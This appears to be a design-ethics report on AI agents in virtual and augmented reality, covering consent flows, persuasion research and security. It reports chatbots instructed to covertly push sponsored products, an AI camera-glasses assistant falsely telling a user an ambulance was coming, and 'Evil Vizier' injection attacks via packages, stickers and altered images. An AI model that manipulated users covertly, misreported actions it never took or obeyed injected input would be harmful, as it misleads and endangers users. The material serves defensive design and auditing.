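Ramirez and LaBarge (2018), in *Real moral problems in the use of virtual reality*, propose a limit on what anyone may offer at all. Under their Equivalence Principle, an experience that would be wrong to allow in reality is also wrong to allow in a "virtually real" setting. A setting is virtually real when it combines perspectival fidelity, meaning that the user experiences events from a viewpoint much like their own, with context realism, meaning that events unfold much as they would in the real world. They argue that people treat such experiences as if they were real, so the reasons for protecting people in reality still apply.

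The answer depends on which of those reasons carry over to VR. Letting students walk off a real plank 80 storeys up would be wrong because they would die. Daugherty and colleagues' students did it in VR and stepped onto a flat floor. They felt some of the terror but did not fall, so the principle gives a sensible answer only when applied to the fear.

Another objection starts from Juul's (2019) argument in *Virtual Reality* that VR always implements its source material selectively. Juul is discussing whether virtual objects are real, not how to treat users, but if he is right, no virtual experience fully matches its real counterpart. This is difficult to use as a defence because the missing parts may not be the ones that matter. Madary and Metzinger cite a VR version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which participants reacted as if the electric shocks they were giving were real,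 even though they believed the shocks were virtual.

Consent also complicates the principle. Chasing a stranger with an axe is wrong, but an actor in a haunted-house attraction may do something similar to a visitor who has bought a ticket. The fair comparison is with a real person who has agreed to the same thing in the same way. In the ghost story, the agent would be doing something wrong, just as an actor would be if he overheard a visitor mention their dead father and imitated him ten minutes later, despite the ticket. Ramirez and LaBarge offer the principle as a heuristic, and it works better as a question in a design review than as a rule for software to apply.

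### When somebody else controls the avatar

In the best-known early case, text alone was enough to hurt people. Madary and Metzinger recount it from a 1993 article by the journalist Julian Dibbell. Players in LambdaMOO, a shared virtual world, typed and read descriptions, and had no visible virtual body that they could feel was their own. A player called Mr Bungle used a "voodoo doll" program to control other people's characters and make them perform sexual acts. Users were outraged, and at least one person whose character he had controlled reported psychological trauma.

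Later cases involved visible avatars. According to Farrell, the manipulation of an avatar in Second Life, a virtual world shown on ordinary screens, led to a case in Brussels in 2007 and a debate about "virtual rape". In the VR archery game QuiVr, a player reported feeling physically violated when someone groped her avatar. In 2021, a user of Meta's Horizon Worlds reported a gang rape by several avatars. These individual reports show that such acts can cause serious distress, but not how often.

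In the two headset cases, the attackers touched the victim's avatar without taking control of it. An agent that can move the avatar's limbs has a power closer to Mr Bungle's, and the user may experience that avatar as their own body. Even a well-intentioned agent therefore needs consent for what it makes the avatar do. A user's consent to a demonstration of a dance step does not cover letting the agent put their avatar's arms around another person.

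The law gave these victims little help. Farrell writes that the Second Life case could not be classed as a crime because nobody had made physical contact. The lawyer TJ Grimaldi, whom Farrell cites, adds that avatars have no legal personhood, so there is no recognised victim or perpetrator, and that it is unclear which country's courts have jurisdiction. These obstacles apply mainly to assault, since threats and harassment do not generally require touch. If an AI agent commits the act, there may be no hostile player to prosecute, only the company that gave the agent access to the avatar.

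VRChat and Rec Room added personal boundary settings only after widespread reports of harassment. One common tool, the personal space bubble, makes other avatars invisible when they come too close. Homayouni and Zytko report that knowing an invisible person is still trying to harm you can itself be traumatic. They also point out that a bubble cannot protect a physical body in augmented reality.

### Four designs from virtual dating

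Most work on consent design in VR concerns dating, where misunderstandings about consent can do harm. For *The Dating Metaverse*, Zytko and Chan (2023) held three workshops in which 18 people aged 18 to 26 built models of safety features from Lego, clay and paper. Drawing on the participants' ideas, Zytko and Chan define harm as an unwanted experience that happens because users cannot agree to it or refuse it beforehand. Blocking and reporting help only after the harm has occurred.

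Under this definition, an event can harm one user and delight another, which makes the definition suitable for a ghost story. But it can't replace the fixed ceilings, because a strobe light that triggers a seizure is harmful even if the user willingly agreed to it.

*Beyond Affirmative Consent* describes four models from a speculative study of VR dating with 16 women and LGBTQIA+ participants. In *Affirmative Consent and Gendered Harm in VR/AR Dating*, Barkallah and Zytko (2026) report the same four models from design sessions with 17 people, in five groups that each worked for more than six hours. The last column of the table adapts the models to the ghost story.

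| Model | How it works in dating | Ghost-story version |
|---|---|---|
| Visual consent | Colours, auras or pop-ups make a person's boundaries visible | A light on the user's virtual sleeve shows whether touch is on |
| Consent to stimulus | Users first opt in to feeling a stimulus, then agree to the specific actions that trigger it | The user switches on the vest, then separately allows a hand on the back |
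| Agent-mediated consent | An AI "consent agent" helps set preferences beforehand and can step in during an interaction | A separate program objects when the story approaches an excluded topic |
| Environmental consent | The space determines what is possible and informs people before they enter | Each door shows the highest level of fear behind it |

Consent to stimulus is the most useful of these for a device with several control channels. One of Barkallah and Zytko's participants wanted haptic touch blocked until both people had ticked a box. Ley and Rambukkana observe that haptic devices now let someone touch a person in another room or country. If two people play the ghost story together, the vests should work only if both have agreed, and the lower of their fear settings should apply to any event they share.

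AI agents can mediate consent in two very different ways. Barkallah and Zytko describe an agent that helps users express preferences and can intervene, while *Beyond Affirmative Consent* describes AI agents that communicate consent on behalf of sexual partners. If an agent wrongly refuses on the user's behalf, the user at worst misses something they would have enjoyed. To accept, the agent has to predict what the user wants, and even a correct prediction that someone would consent is not consent. A consent agent should therefore be able to block an event but never authorise one.

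The studies did not measure whether any of the four models reduces harm. Participants imagined features for a future product. Some of Homayouni and Zytko's participants also found interactions they could not make fully consensual, because a user cannot always find out who is behind an avatar.

### An assistant that explains the choice

More modestly, AI can help people understand what they are agreeing to. Freiberger, Dresch and colleagues (2026), in *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?*, built a mock VR app store and asked 21 people to choose among productivity apps. Everyone browsed first without help, then once with a text chat and once with a talking avatar; half used the avatar first. With both the chat and the avatar, a language model rated each app's privacy policy with ten red, yellow or green lights and answered questions about it.

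Participants rarely chose an app for its privacy, but they did rule apps out because of poor ratings. Price, usefulness and looks mattered more in the final choice. Some participants enjoyed talking to the avatar, but one hated its stare. The chat let people reread answers, though some found so much text overwhelming. Two participants also found the ten lights overwhelming.

The evidence comes from interviews, so it reflects how well people felt they understood the policies. The assistant may have misread some policies, and one participant said they would check its answers against the original text. The unassisted session always came first, so practice may explain some of the care participants took in the later one. Still, if people use such information mainly to find reasons to refuse, a consent screen should first show the worst thing that agreeing would allow, in text the user can reread.

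### Why the agent should not ask the question

The assistant in that experiment gained nothing from any particular choice, but the ghost-story agent would gain from the user's consent if its developer rewarded it for long sessions. It could wait to ask until the user was most excited, use the voice of their favourite character, and reword the question after each refusal. If the developer also trained it on users' answers, the training would favour whatever wording produced agreement, even if no one at the company intended it.

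Repetition alone can distort the result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a user says yes each time the agent asks to raise the fear level. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one yes in ten requests is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If the agent could keep asking after each refusal, it would get permission in about two sessions out of three from someone who nearly always says no. After a refusal, it must not ask again for the rest of the session. The user can withdraw consent at any time.

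As with the questions about sickness, ordinary software should ask for consent in fixed wording and store the answers where the agent cannot change them. The company still profits when users agree, so a conflict of interest remains, but the request no longer adapts to each user. Outsiders can inspect the fixed wording, and the company can publish how many people decline, since a very low number may mean that refusing is harder than it looks.

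Asking for consent too often would spoil the story, and people may prefer a system that doesn't ask. O'Hagan and colleagues mention Memoro, a memory assistant whose users preferred the version that offered information unprompted to the one that waited for a query. These are reasons to choose carefully when to ask, but they don't justify treating silence as consent.

### A consent flow for the ghost story

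Before the story begins, the user chooses settings on a phone or in a brightly lit virtual room. The software asks whether figures may appear suddenly, whether the vest may touch the user, whether characters may refer to anything the user says about their own life, and whether the limiter may read the user's heart rate. Every answer defaults to no, and the user can still play the story without changing any of them. The screen shows the strongest event that a yes would permit next to each question. It also displays the warning that Madary and Metzinger recommend in one sentence, with a button that opens further details.

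The user then tries a sample at level 2, because the label means little until they have felt it. In the lit kitchen, they hear distant footsteps, see a figure at the far end of the room and, if they have allowed touch, feel a weak pulse from the vest. They must stop the sample twice, once by gesture and once by voice, before the door to the hall unlocks, so that if either method fails, they find out while they are still calm. But the same footsteps will be worse in the dark, and level 2 gives a poor idea of level 6, so completing the sample does not count as consent to everything that follows.

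For that reason, the software asks again before each increase. Once the user's distress has fallen, it names the next level, gives an example and offers three buttons of equal size: go up, stay at this level, or finish. If the user doesn't choose, the level stays the same. After a refusal, the software does not ask again, but the user can open the menu in any kitchen and raise the level one step at a time. They cannot go past level 6 because higher levels are untested, so nobody could tell them what they were agreeing to.

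The stop gesture should be something a frightened person might do anyway, such as bringing both hands to the face or the headset. Cameras can lose track of hands that close, so the software should also count hands disappearing near the face as a stop. A controller button should work too. The spoken command should be "stop", because a panicking player may forget a safe word. People acting out scenes of force often agree on a safe word so that "no" and "stop" can remain part of the scene, but a mistaken stop does very little harm here, so even a "stop" shouted at a ghost should count. A scream is more ambiguous, so it could lower the level until the next kitchen without ending the story.

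The experience with personal space bubbles suggests that hiding the ghost when the user asks to stop would not be enough if they could still hear it breathing behind them. The agent gets no chance to reply, so it can't use a child's voice to beg the user to stay. The software waits until the real room has returned before asking whether the user wants to finish or continue without that kind of event.

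The debrief shows the user what they could not have known at the time: which events the agent chose, which of those drew on the user's own words, and when the limiter acted in response to their heart rate. The user then says whether anything happened that they would not have agreed to. If so, that event is removed from their story and the answer goes to the developer, who should treat a rising share of such answers as a failure of the consent screen, even if everybody ticked the boxes. Approval afterwards does not make up for missing consent, because people can enjoy something they had the right to refuse.

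The next day, users should get the same questions about feelings of unreality that a developer would ask test volunteers. Madary and Metzinger suspect that heavy VR use might trigger symptoms of depersonalisation/derealisation disorder, in which such feelings persist. They acknowledge that the link is speculative, so users' answers would be useful evidence.

### People under stress or pressure

A frightened user may say yes just to be done with the question. The software should therefore accept a refusal at any moment but accept a request for more only when the user is calm, so it should ask in a calm setting, such as the kitchen. It should also not accept requests for more from anyone who is drunk or exhausted, although a headset will often fail to detect this. Unsure users tend to copy their avatar, so an agent must not demonstrate an answer, for instance by moving the avatar's hand towards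 a button.

Some people are calm but not free to refuse. An employee whose manager assigns VR training may agree to everything on the consent form. Employees need an equivalent course without the headset, and the manager should not see who chose it. Madary and Metzinger discuss using virtual scenes to build violent offenders' empathy for their victims. They do not object to voluntary participation, but they foresee governments making such treatment compulsory. Even an offer of earlier release would make it hard to tell whether participation was voluntary or compulsory.

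Patients may assume that a VR treatment is better because it is new, and consent to it out of false hope. Madary and Metzinger want researchers to be open about their uncertainty, to screen volunteers for psychiatric vulnerability, and to test clinical applications only with certified medical staff present.

### Children

A parent's permission and the child's own agreement are both necessary, and either the parent or the child should be able to end the session. A parent may set stricter limits but may not switch off the child's stop command.

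Parents cannot give well-informed permission for a child to use an adaptive ghost story, because the safety research on children is still thin. Madary and Metzinger noted in 2016 that most VR research had studied adults, and for minutes rather than hours. The children's version should therefore have no hidden redirection and no agent that adjusts the fear. It should use fixed scenes that parents can watch first, so that they aren't agreeing to something that hasn't been written yet. If children can meet other people in it, it also needs barriers against strangers. Zytko and Chan cite research that found alarmingly few barriers between children and adults in social VR.

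Families share headsets, so a child may pick up a device that still holds an adult's consent answers. The headset could try to recognise who is wearing it. Freiberger and colleagues cite research that identified individuals among 55,541 people with 94% accuracy from 100 seconds of movement data. But this would mean collecting identifying data about a child to protect them, and the child could be exposed to effects the adult had agreed to while the headset collected it. A simpler rule is for the headset to return to the children's version whenever it is taken off, and stay there until an adult enters a code.

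## Prevent persuasion that exploits immersion

A user who has agreed to a frightening story has not agreed to buy anything in it. Suppose the developer of the ghost story starts selling extra chapters, and a torch manufacturer pays to have one of its torches placed on the virtual hall table. The agent could then use what it knows about the user's speech, gaze and movements to sell torches while staying within every limit on light, sound and fear.

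The company may write the sales goal into the agent's prompt, but an agent can also learn to persuade without being told to. Suppose 8% of players buy the next chapter when a menu offers it, and 12% when a lost child in the story begs them not to leave. If the developer rewards the agent for purchases during training, the training will favour the begging.

### The control loop

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, compares such a system to a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a house and switches the heater on or off to reach a target. In his version, the user takes the place of the house, and the target is something a sponsor wants, such as getting the user into a particular shop. The system repeats four steps:

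1. The agent tries to influence one particular person.
2. Sensors pick up how that person reacts.
3. The agent adjusts its tactic to suit the reaction.
4. It starts again, and continues until it reaches the goal.

Rosenberg imagines a user wearing AR glasses in a coffeehouse. While the user looks away, the glasses add a lifelike couple at the next table chatting about how much they like their new car. The user thinks this is an overheard conversation between other customers. If the user's attention drifts when the couple mention the sound system and returns when they mention the engine, the couple talk about the engine.

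Rosenberg argues in *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation* that AI systems are likely to be much better than human salespeople at adjusting their pitch to the customer. He cites a 2024 experiment in which people who debated GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. A platform can also remember which tactics worked on a user, who may think they are meeting a new character each time.

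The thermostat comparison is imperfect because a heater reliably warms a house, while no argument reliably convinces a person. A system can therefore go through all four steps and achieve little. The danger depends on how persuasive the agent is to begin with, how much it can learn from the sensors, and how much it gains by adjusting.

### How well models persuade in text and speech

The most detailed evidence on selling comes from text chats. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. They had marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

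| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

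Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The warning and labels had no statistically significant effect on what people chose. Results were similar for all five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but the tactics most closely linked to success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. A reviewer who reads only what an agent says about the sponsor's torch could therefore miss most of the persuasion. Participants were choosing a free book, however, and people may resist more when they are spending their own money on something expensive.

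Models can also shift opinions in spoken conversation, even without instructions to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 616 people either to talk to GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far, or to record their own views without any AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model instructed to hold the position "not far enough" moved opinions 0.96 points in that direction compared with the recording group. A model holding the opposite position moved them 0.38 points. A model with no assigned position still moved opinions 0.37 points towards "not far enough", so an operator can influence users without choosing to.

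GPT-4o flattered or accommodated users in nearly every conversation. People rated those conversations as more persuasive, but their opinions did not shift more in them. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether a companion influenced them. The experiment tested one model, since retired, on one topic. It had no text group, so it does not show whether speech persuades better than writing. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) also reports that spoken AI arguments moved opinions more than control dialogues did, but its audio group had only 24 people.

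A model small enough to run on the headset itself could be persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a study of political persuasion with 76,977 participants and 19 models, and concludes that training methods matter more than size alone.

### What body signals add

A headset can collect far more about a user's reactions than a shopping website can. Gaze data shows what someone is looking at, and movement data can identify them, according to research cited by Freiberger and colleagues. Feelings are harder to infer, and an agent learns more from a user saying "that's too expensive" than from their pulse.

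An agent might still benefit from signals it cannot interpret correctly. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear VR headsets and hold four spoken conversations each, in which a chatbot argued against one of their opinions (*Sensed but Not Told*). In two conversations, the chatbot received heart rate and pupil size measurements from every turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither. Participants did not learn until halfway through the session that the chatbot could read these signals.

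Before they knew about the sensing, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it (95% range for the difference 0.66 to 2.17). Across the whole session, participants shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale with sensing than without it (0.06 to 1.07). They moved towards that position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

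After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in the ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but there was no clear evidence that its effect on opinions shrank. Since everyone learned about it at the same point, the change in ratings could also have come from tiredness or familiarity. Knowing about the sensing did not make it easy to recognise, and one participant said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

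The experiment does not show that the body signals made the chatbot more persuasive. With sensing on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more statements, which might be more persuasive regardless of the user's pulse. A fairer comparison would use the same instructions for both versions but give one of them another person's heart rate. Wei and colleagues also cite large studies in which tailoring messages to individuals added little to a strong general approach.

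This is the closest test yet of Rosenberg's loop, but the chatbot had no sponsor and no visible character, and the virtual room was plain. No study has yet tested the whole loop in a headset, with a commercial goal, a scene that changes with the user's reactions, and an agent that learns which tactics work on that person.

### Whether a virtual body or a headset adds to the effect

A character with a face and voice can persuade better than text. In *Whale You Go Green*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 people to speak with one of four animated characters, type to a chatbot, or have no conversation. The characters were a beluga whale, an unnamed woman, and likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson. Immediately afterwards, people who had spoken with any of the four characters chose more sustainable products than those who had typed to the chatbot (regression coefficients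 of 0.40 to 0.60).

The unnamed woman and the chatbot had the same facts and similarly neutral identities, so the difference between them probably came from the way people interacted with them. But the woman combined a face, a voice and spoken conversation, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also took place on ordinary screens, and participants made no real purchases. About two months later, after another session in between, only the whale group still chose significantly more sustainable products than people who had no conversation, and half the participants had dropped out by then.

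Other results are weaker. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite an immersive study in which giving the agent a body increased presence but did not reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks.

Headsets seem to make messages slightly more persuasive. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Present, empathetic, and persuaded*, pooled 25 results on stories told in more and less immersive media. Greater immersion had a strong effect on presence, the feeling of being "there", but only a small one on persuasion. Boomgaarden, Nikolaou and Schwabe, in *Changing social attitudes with Virtual Reality*, pooled 50 findings and concluded that VR changes social attitudes more than non-immersive media do, but that embodiment does not alter the size of the effect. *Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality*, which covers 85 studies, reports a small to moderate effect on responses to stigmatised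 groups.

Much of this research concerns sympathy for other people and may not apply to sales. A small average effect could still matter commercially if an agent talks to millions of users. For a single user, the evidence suggests that the agent's assigned goal is a greater concern than the headset.

### Persuaders who copy the user

People often like those who unconsciously copy their posture and gestures, and a headset gives an agent the data to do this on purpose. In *Digital chameleons* (2005), a virtual character presented an argument while either copying the listener's head movements with a four-second delay or replaying another person's movements. The copying character was more persuasive and made a better impression, and listeners did not notice the copying. In *Detecting digital chameleons* (2008), Bailenson, Yee and colleagues asked people to tell a human partner from a computer.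 People did worse than chance when the computer copied them.

Later results are much weaker. In *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, Hale and Hamilton (2016) first had 50 people take turns with virtual characters describing photographs. People felt slightly more rapport with a character that copied them, but did not trust it more. In a second study, with 40 people and an analysis plan registered in advance, copying had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust. People were also no more likely to follow the advice of a character that copied them in a virtual maze.

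The second study had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the first one's. It did not measure agreement with an argument, so it does not directly contradict the 2005 result, but it makes it less likely that copying persuades people by winning their trust. In the first study, people noticed the copying more often when the delay was shorter: 11 of 36 detected it at one second, compared with one of 26 at three seconds. *Using mimicry of body movements by a virtual agent* describes another small experiment, in which copying improved answers to only one of three questions about comfort.

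An agent could also blend the user's facial features into its own. Jeremy Bailenson, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues reported in 2008 that voters preferred unfamiliar candidates whose photographs had been blended with the voters' own faces. The blending did not sway strong partisans when the candidates were George W. Bush and John Kerry. The researchers used still photographs, so their results are only indirect evidence about a talking character in a headset.

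A system can go further and use the person's whole likeness. Sun Joo Ahn and Bailenson found in 2011 that people could come to prefer a brand after seeing a virtual version of themselves endorse it. The likeness can also be an older version of the user, as in the experiment on retirement savings. *Future You* (2025) describes a system that ages the user's photograph, clones their voice and lets them talk to the result. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn report that its text, voice and avatar versions had similar effects, so the animated likeness may add little to the effect of the conversation.

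Rosenberg proposes banning agents from copying a user's face, voice, gestures or speech patterns. The evidence that these tactics work is mixed, but a designer loses little by following the rule, because a ghost or shop assistant doesn't need to resemble the user. The agent should also not exploit the Proteus effect by redesigning the user's own avatar to make them more willing to spend.

### Memories of virtual events

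Persuasion could also work through memory, if people later mistake something they saw in VR for something that happened. Kathryn Segovia and Jeremy Bailenson tested this with 81 children in 2009. Primary-school children who watched their virtual double do something they had never done were more likely than children who received no prompt to remember it as real. But imagining the event also increased false memories. Preschool children formed them at similar rates whatever the researchers showed them.

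The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to think VR is worse than imagination, and adults may be better at telling the two apart. But someone could still remember a torch as reliable after seeing it work only in a virtual haunted house sponsored by its manufacturer. A list of the sponsored objects they encountered, sent to their phone after the session, would help them check that memory.

### Deceptive design in a headset

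Deceptive design, also called dark patterns, steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. On a website, it might be a countdown clock or a hidden cancel button. An agent that controls the whole scene can build this kind of pressure into the story. The table gives invented examples.

| Tactic | How the ghost story could use it | What a reviewer can require |
|---|---|---|
| Placement in the line of sight | The sponsor's torch appears wherever the user looks | Sponsored objects stay in fixed places and get no extra light |
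| Blocked exit | An offer fills the doorway the user needs to leave through | The exit and the stop gesture work while an offer is open |
| Urgency staged as danger | A ghost comes closer until the user buys the torch | No offers until the user is calm |
| Pleading companion | The lost child cries when the user tries to leave | Characters cannot react to the user leaving |
| Missing alternatives | A free candle disappears just before the user reaches the table | Free options stay available next to paid ones |

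People can ignore a countdown clock, but they may step back from an approaching ghost before they have time to think. A companion that appears as a pleading child may make users feel cruel for leaving even when they know it isn't real, especially after an hour in its company.

In mixed reality, these tactics can affect choices about real places. Rosenberg describes a shop where a customer's glasses make the more expensive aisles look brighter, and virtual barriers that keep people away from things the operator doesn't want them to see. Researchers already build agents that direct people to real objects. *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026) describes a virtual dog that appears on the floor of the user's room and turns its body and attention towards a real rubbish bin. A similar dog could be used to lead people to a sponsor's shop.

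### What people say they fear

*Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents* (Bozkir and Kasneci, 2025) surveyed 1,036 people in Germany about talking to AI agents in XR. On scales from 1 to 5, concern about security and privacy averaged about 3.7, concern about social effects about 3.5, and trust about 2.7. Participants still expected the agents to be enjoyable and easy to use.

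Participants' concerns did not differ significantly between mixed and virtual reality, between simple voice commands and a language model, or between processing on the headset and in the cloud. They also ranked 12 kinds of data from most to least worrying. Location came first, with an average rank of 4.3, followed by video and audio. Eye tracking averaged 5.7, heart rate 7.9 and body temperature 9.1.

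These rankings are a poor guide to which data an agent could use to persuade someone. People worried relatively little about heart rate, yet it was one of the two signals Wei and colleagues gave their chatbot. People may worry more about location because they already know how others can misuse it.

The survey cannot show how people would react to an actual agent, because participants only read a description and saw a picture. Only 190 had ever owned XR glasses, and 96 currently used XR. The main questionnaire also did not measure fear of manipulation separately. Low concern about a type of data therefore does not amount to permission to use it.

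### Telling help from manipulation

Banning all persuasion in XR would also prevent useful applications. Therapists encourage patients to face virtual spiders, employers use fire drills to change how staff respond to an alarm, and a health service might want to help people stop smoking. Hirzle, Jiang and Hornbæk (2026), in *Experiencing Change*, point out that technologies for changing behaviour have had limited success because they mainly offer information, and that XR could offer experiences instead. But anything that makes XR better at helping people change their habits could also make it better at selling to them.

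The EU bans some manipulative AI, but designers need a test that also covers systems the ban leaves out. Three questions separate most of the cases:

1. Whose goal is the agent pursuing?
2. Does the user know about the goal and the methods?
3. Can the user resist, and refuse without losing anything else?

The spider therapy is acceptable if the patient wants to lose the fear, knows that the system responds to sweating, and can stop. A fire drill serves the employer's goal as well as the employee's, so it needs clear disclosure and an equivalent course without the headset. The torch is acceptable only if users can recognise it as an advertisement and finish the story without it.

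A good cause doesn't justify hiding persuasion from users. If a public health agency paid the ghost story's developer to make characters who smoke die first, users might benefit, but they wouldn't know that anyone was trying to influence them. Even a user who asks for help with smoking has not necessarily agreed to a companion that reads their pulse and pleads with them when they are most vulnerable.

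Disclosure alone is not enough to pass the test, since more than half of Salvi and colleagues' participants still chose a sponsored book when they saw the labels. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies an interface that exposes manipulative tactics, warns that alerts during a conversation can become a "protective honeypot" that implicitly reassures users that it is safe to carry on. Because people can recognise manipulation without resisting it, testers should measure what users choose, not just whether they notice the warning. In serious cases, the software should end the conversation.

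### Controls a reviewer can check

Body signals should not influence rewards, prices, offers or the choice of sales tactic. In the ghost story, they already go only to the limiter. A reviewer can check this by tracing where the data goes, then replaying the same session many times with a calm pulse and a racing one. The racing pulse may make the story milder, but the offers should not change. Wei and colleagues recommend a no-sensing mode, which removes both the signals and the instructions to act on them but keeps the service available.

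The developer should also avoid rewarding the agent for purchases or time spent in the headset, because even without body signals the agent can learn which words prolong a session. Rosenberg suggests banning stored records of how individual users respond to persuasive tactics. A reviewer should look for such records in the agent's memory as well as in the company's customer database.

Sponsored objects need a visible mark, such as the glow or shimmer Rosenberg proposes, and sponsored characters should say who is paying before they start selling. The limiter should add the mark, as it does when the agent controls an avatar. Testers can ask users to point out everything sponsored in the scene and count what they miss.

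The companion and the seller should be separate programs. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals, because a label does not change how the model argues. In the ghost story, ordinary software would sell chapters from a menu in the lit kitchen, with fixed wording and no time limit. The companion would not know which objects have sponsors or what the user has bought. If the user asks it which torch to buy, it should send them to the menu. To test this, a reviewer can ask the question in 50 different ways, including while pretending to be frightened.

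Auditors need to see what happened in real sessions. Wei and colleagues recommend logging which body signals were available, when the model received them and which instructions for adapting to them were active. The log should also include every offer, the alternatives shown and what the user chose.

Auditors can test for steering by borrowing Salvi and colleagues' method. Suppose five similar torches lie on the table, and for each test session the auditors choose one at random to be the sponsor's. If nothing in the scene favours it, users should pick it about 20% of the time. Over 400 independent sessions, the standard error is

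√(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02

so about 95% of such audits would give a result between 16% and 24%. This test would probably have caught the chatbot that only placed sponsored books first, at 26.8%, but not the search engine, at 22.4%. It needs real people, because simulated users may not respond to a pleading child in the same way.

Keeping these logs conflicts with Rosenberg's proposal that platforms should not retain data about users' behaviour. A reasonable compromise is to log only test sessions and a small sample of ordinary sessions whose users have agreed to it. The company should store the logs where neither the agent nor the sales team can read them, and delete them after the audit. Otherwise, the company could use the logs to learn which tactics work best on each user.

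## Protect the user from false perceptions and hijacked agents

An agent can mislead a user even when nobody intends it to. In September and October 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which supervises both privacy and AI, tested six pairs of AI camera glasses on sale in the Netherlands. It tested two of the pairs in staged situations where someone's safety depended on the answer. In one, a tester asked for advice on resuscitation, and the assistant replied several times that an ambulance was already on its way, although nobody had called the emergency services.

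The emergency was simulated, according to the authority's statement in Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026), but the authority warns that the same error in a real emergency could delay help, with possibly fatal results. Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) notes that a user who believes the assistant may see no need to call 112, the European emergency number.

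The glasses also made mistakes when reading medicine leaflets and interpreting extreme weather warnings. The authority thinks such glasses could be valuable to people with poor eyesight or limited literacy, but these people are also the least able to check an answer against the leaflet. The tests show that products on general sale make these errors, but they covered only two pairs and cannot show how often the errors occur.

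A designer can prevent the ambulance error more easily than the leaflet error. The phone or headset records whether it has placed a call, so ordinary software can supply that fact and the model doesn't have to infer it. The agent would then be allowed to report an outside action, such as a call, a message or an alarm, only if the system has a record of it. No such record exists for a leaflet, so the headset can at best show the original text, enlarged, next to the agent's answer.

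The ghost story makes the ambulance error more likely because its characters are supposed to invent things. If a user falls against the bookcase and says "I'm hurt, get help", the lost child might answer "Help is coming" because that line fits the story. Software outside the agent should detect a short list of emergency phrases. When a user says one, the software should silence the characters, bring back the real room and show a button that calls for help. It will sometimes interrupt a user who is only acting, but the interruption will last just a few seconds.

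### How outsiders reach the agent

An attacker can often make the agent give wrong answers without breaking into the model, by altering the input it receives. Developers routinely add third-party packages, for instance to supply 3D models, and a malicious package can do its advertised job while interfering with the agent. According to *Evil Vizier*, game engines such as Unity make this easier because they let packages share the scene, whereas web browsers and phones often keep components apart. An attacker can also alter the physical scene, and a printed sticker may be enough.

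*Evil Vizier* demonstrated attacks on four systems, with these results:

| System | What the researchers interfered with | What the user got |
|---|---|---|
| Camera assistant on a Meta Quest 3 | The reply to a spoken question | A refusal, an unrelated story, an advertisement or the wrong direction to a door |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | Stickers and screens in front of the user | The wrong biscuit brand and calorie count, or an advertisement instead of a description |
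| Google's XR-Objects on Android | The image that the model receives | A drink priced at $9,999, false calorie counts, a missing allergy warning or no information |
| Microsoft's LLMR on a HoloLens 2 | The request from which the model writes code | The wrong object, an invisible barrier, deleted objects, or exposed location and motion data |

The false allergy information is probably the most dangerous of these, because a user would notice a $9,999 drink but not a missing warning about nuts.

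Some of the failures happened without an attacker, so a defence that looks only for malicious code would not have caught them. When the researchers looked at a sink containing dishes and a mobile phone and asked the Ray-Ban glasses how to clean what was in front of them, the assistant explained how to wash dishes and did not mention the phone. It also recommended a microwaving time for a bowl that held only a metal spoon. The Quest 3 assistant, which used a different model, warned about metal in the microwave but missed the phone.

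The demonstrations show what is possible on each system, but not how often an attack would succeed or whether a user would act on the answer. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a version of Meta's Llama. Today's models may well be unaffected by the stickers or detect the phone, but a better model does not change what a package inside the game engine is allowed to access.

The researchers' own defence, the GPT-5 check, caught six of 14 attacks. It flagged four of the malicious instructions and four of the resulting programs, with two attacks flagged at both stages. All 14 had got past the model that LLMR uses to inspect code. The test contained only malicious cases, so it did not measure how often GPT-5 would flag harmless code. Fixed restrictions look more promising, because if generated code cannot access the user's location or delete objects that it did not create, nobody needs to work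 out whether a particular program would do either.

An attacker may be able to connect to a device without using a package or a sticker. *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026) reports that several of the six pairs had a flaw that let someone nearby do this without the owner's login details. That person could take photos and videos or retrieve recordings the owner had not yet moved to their phone. One pair also made a recording during the tests without the wearer noticing.

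### Whether people notice

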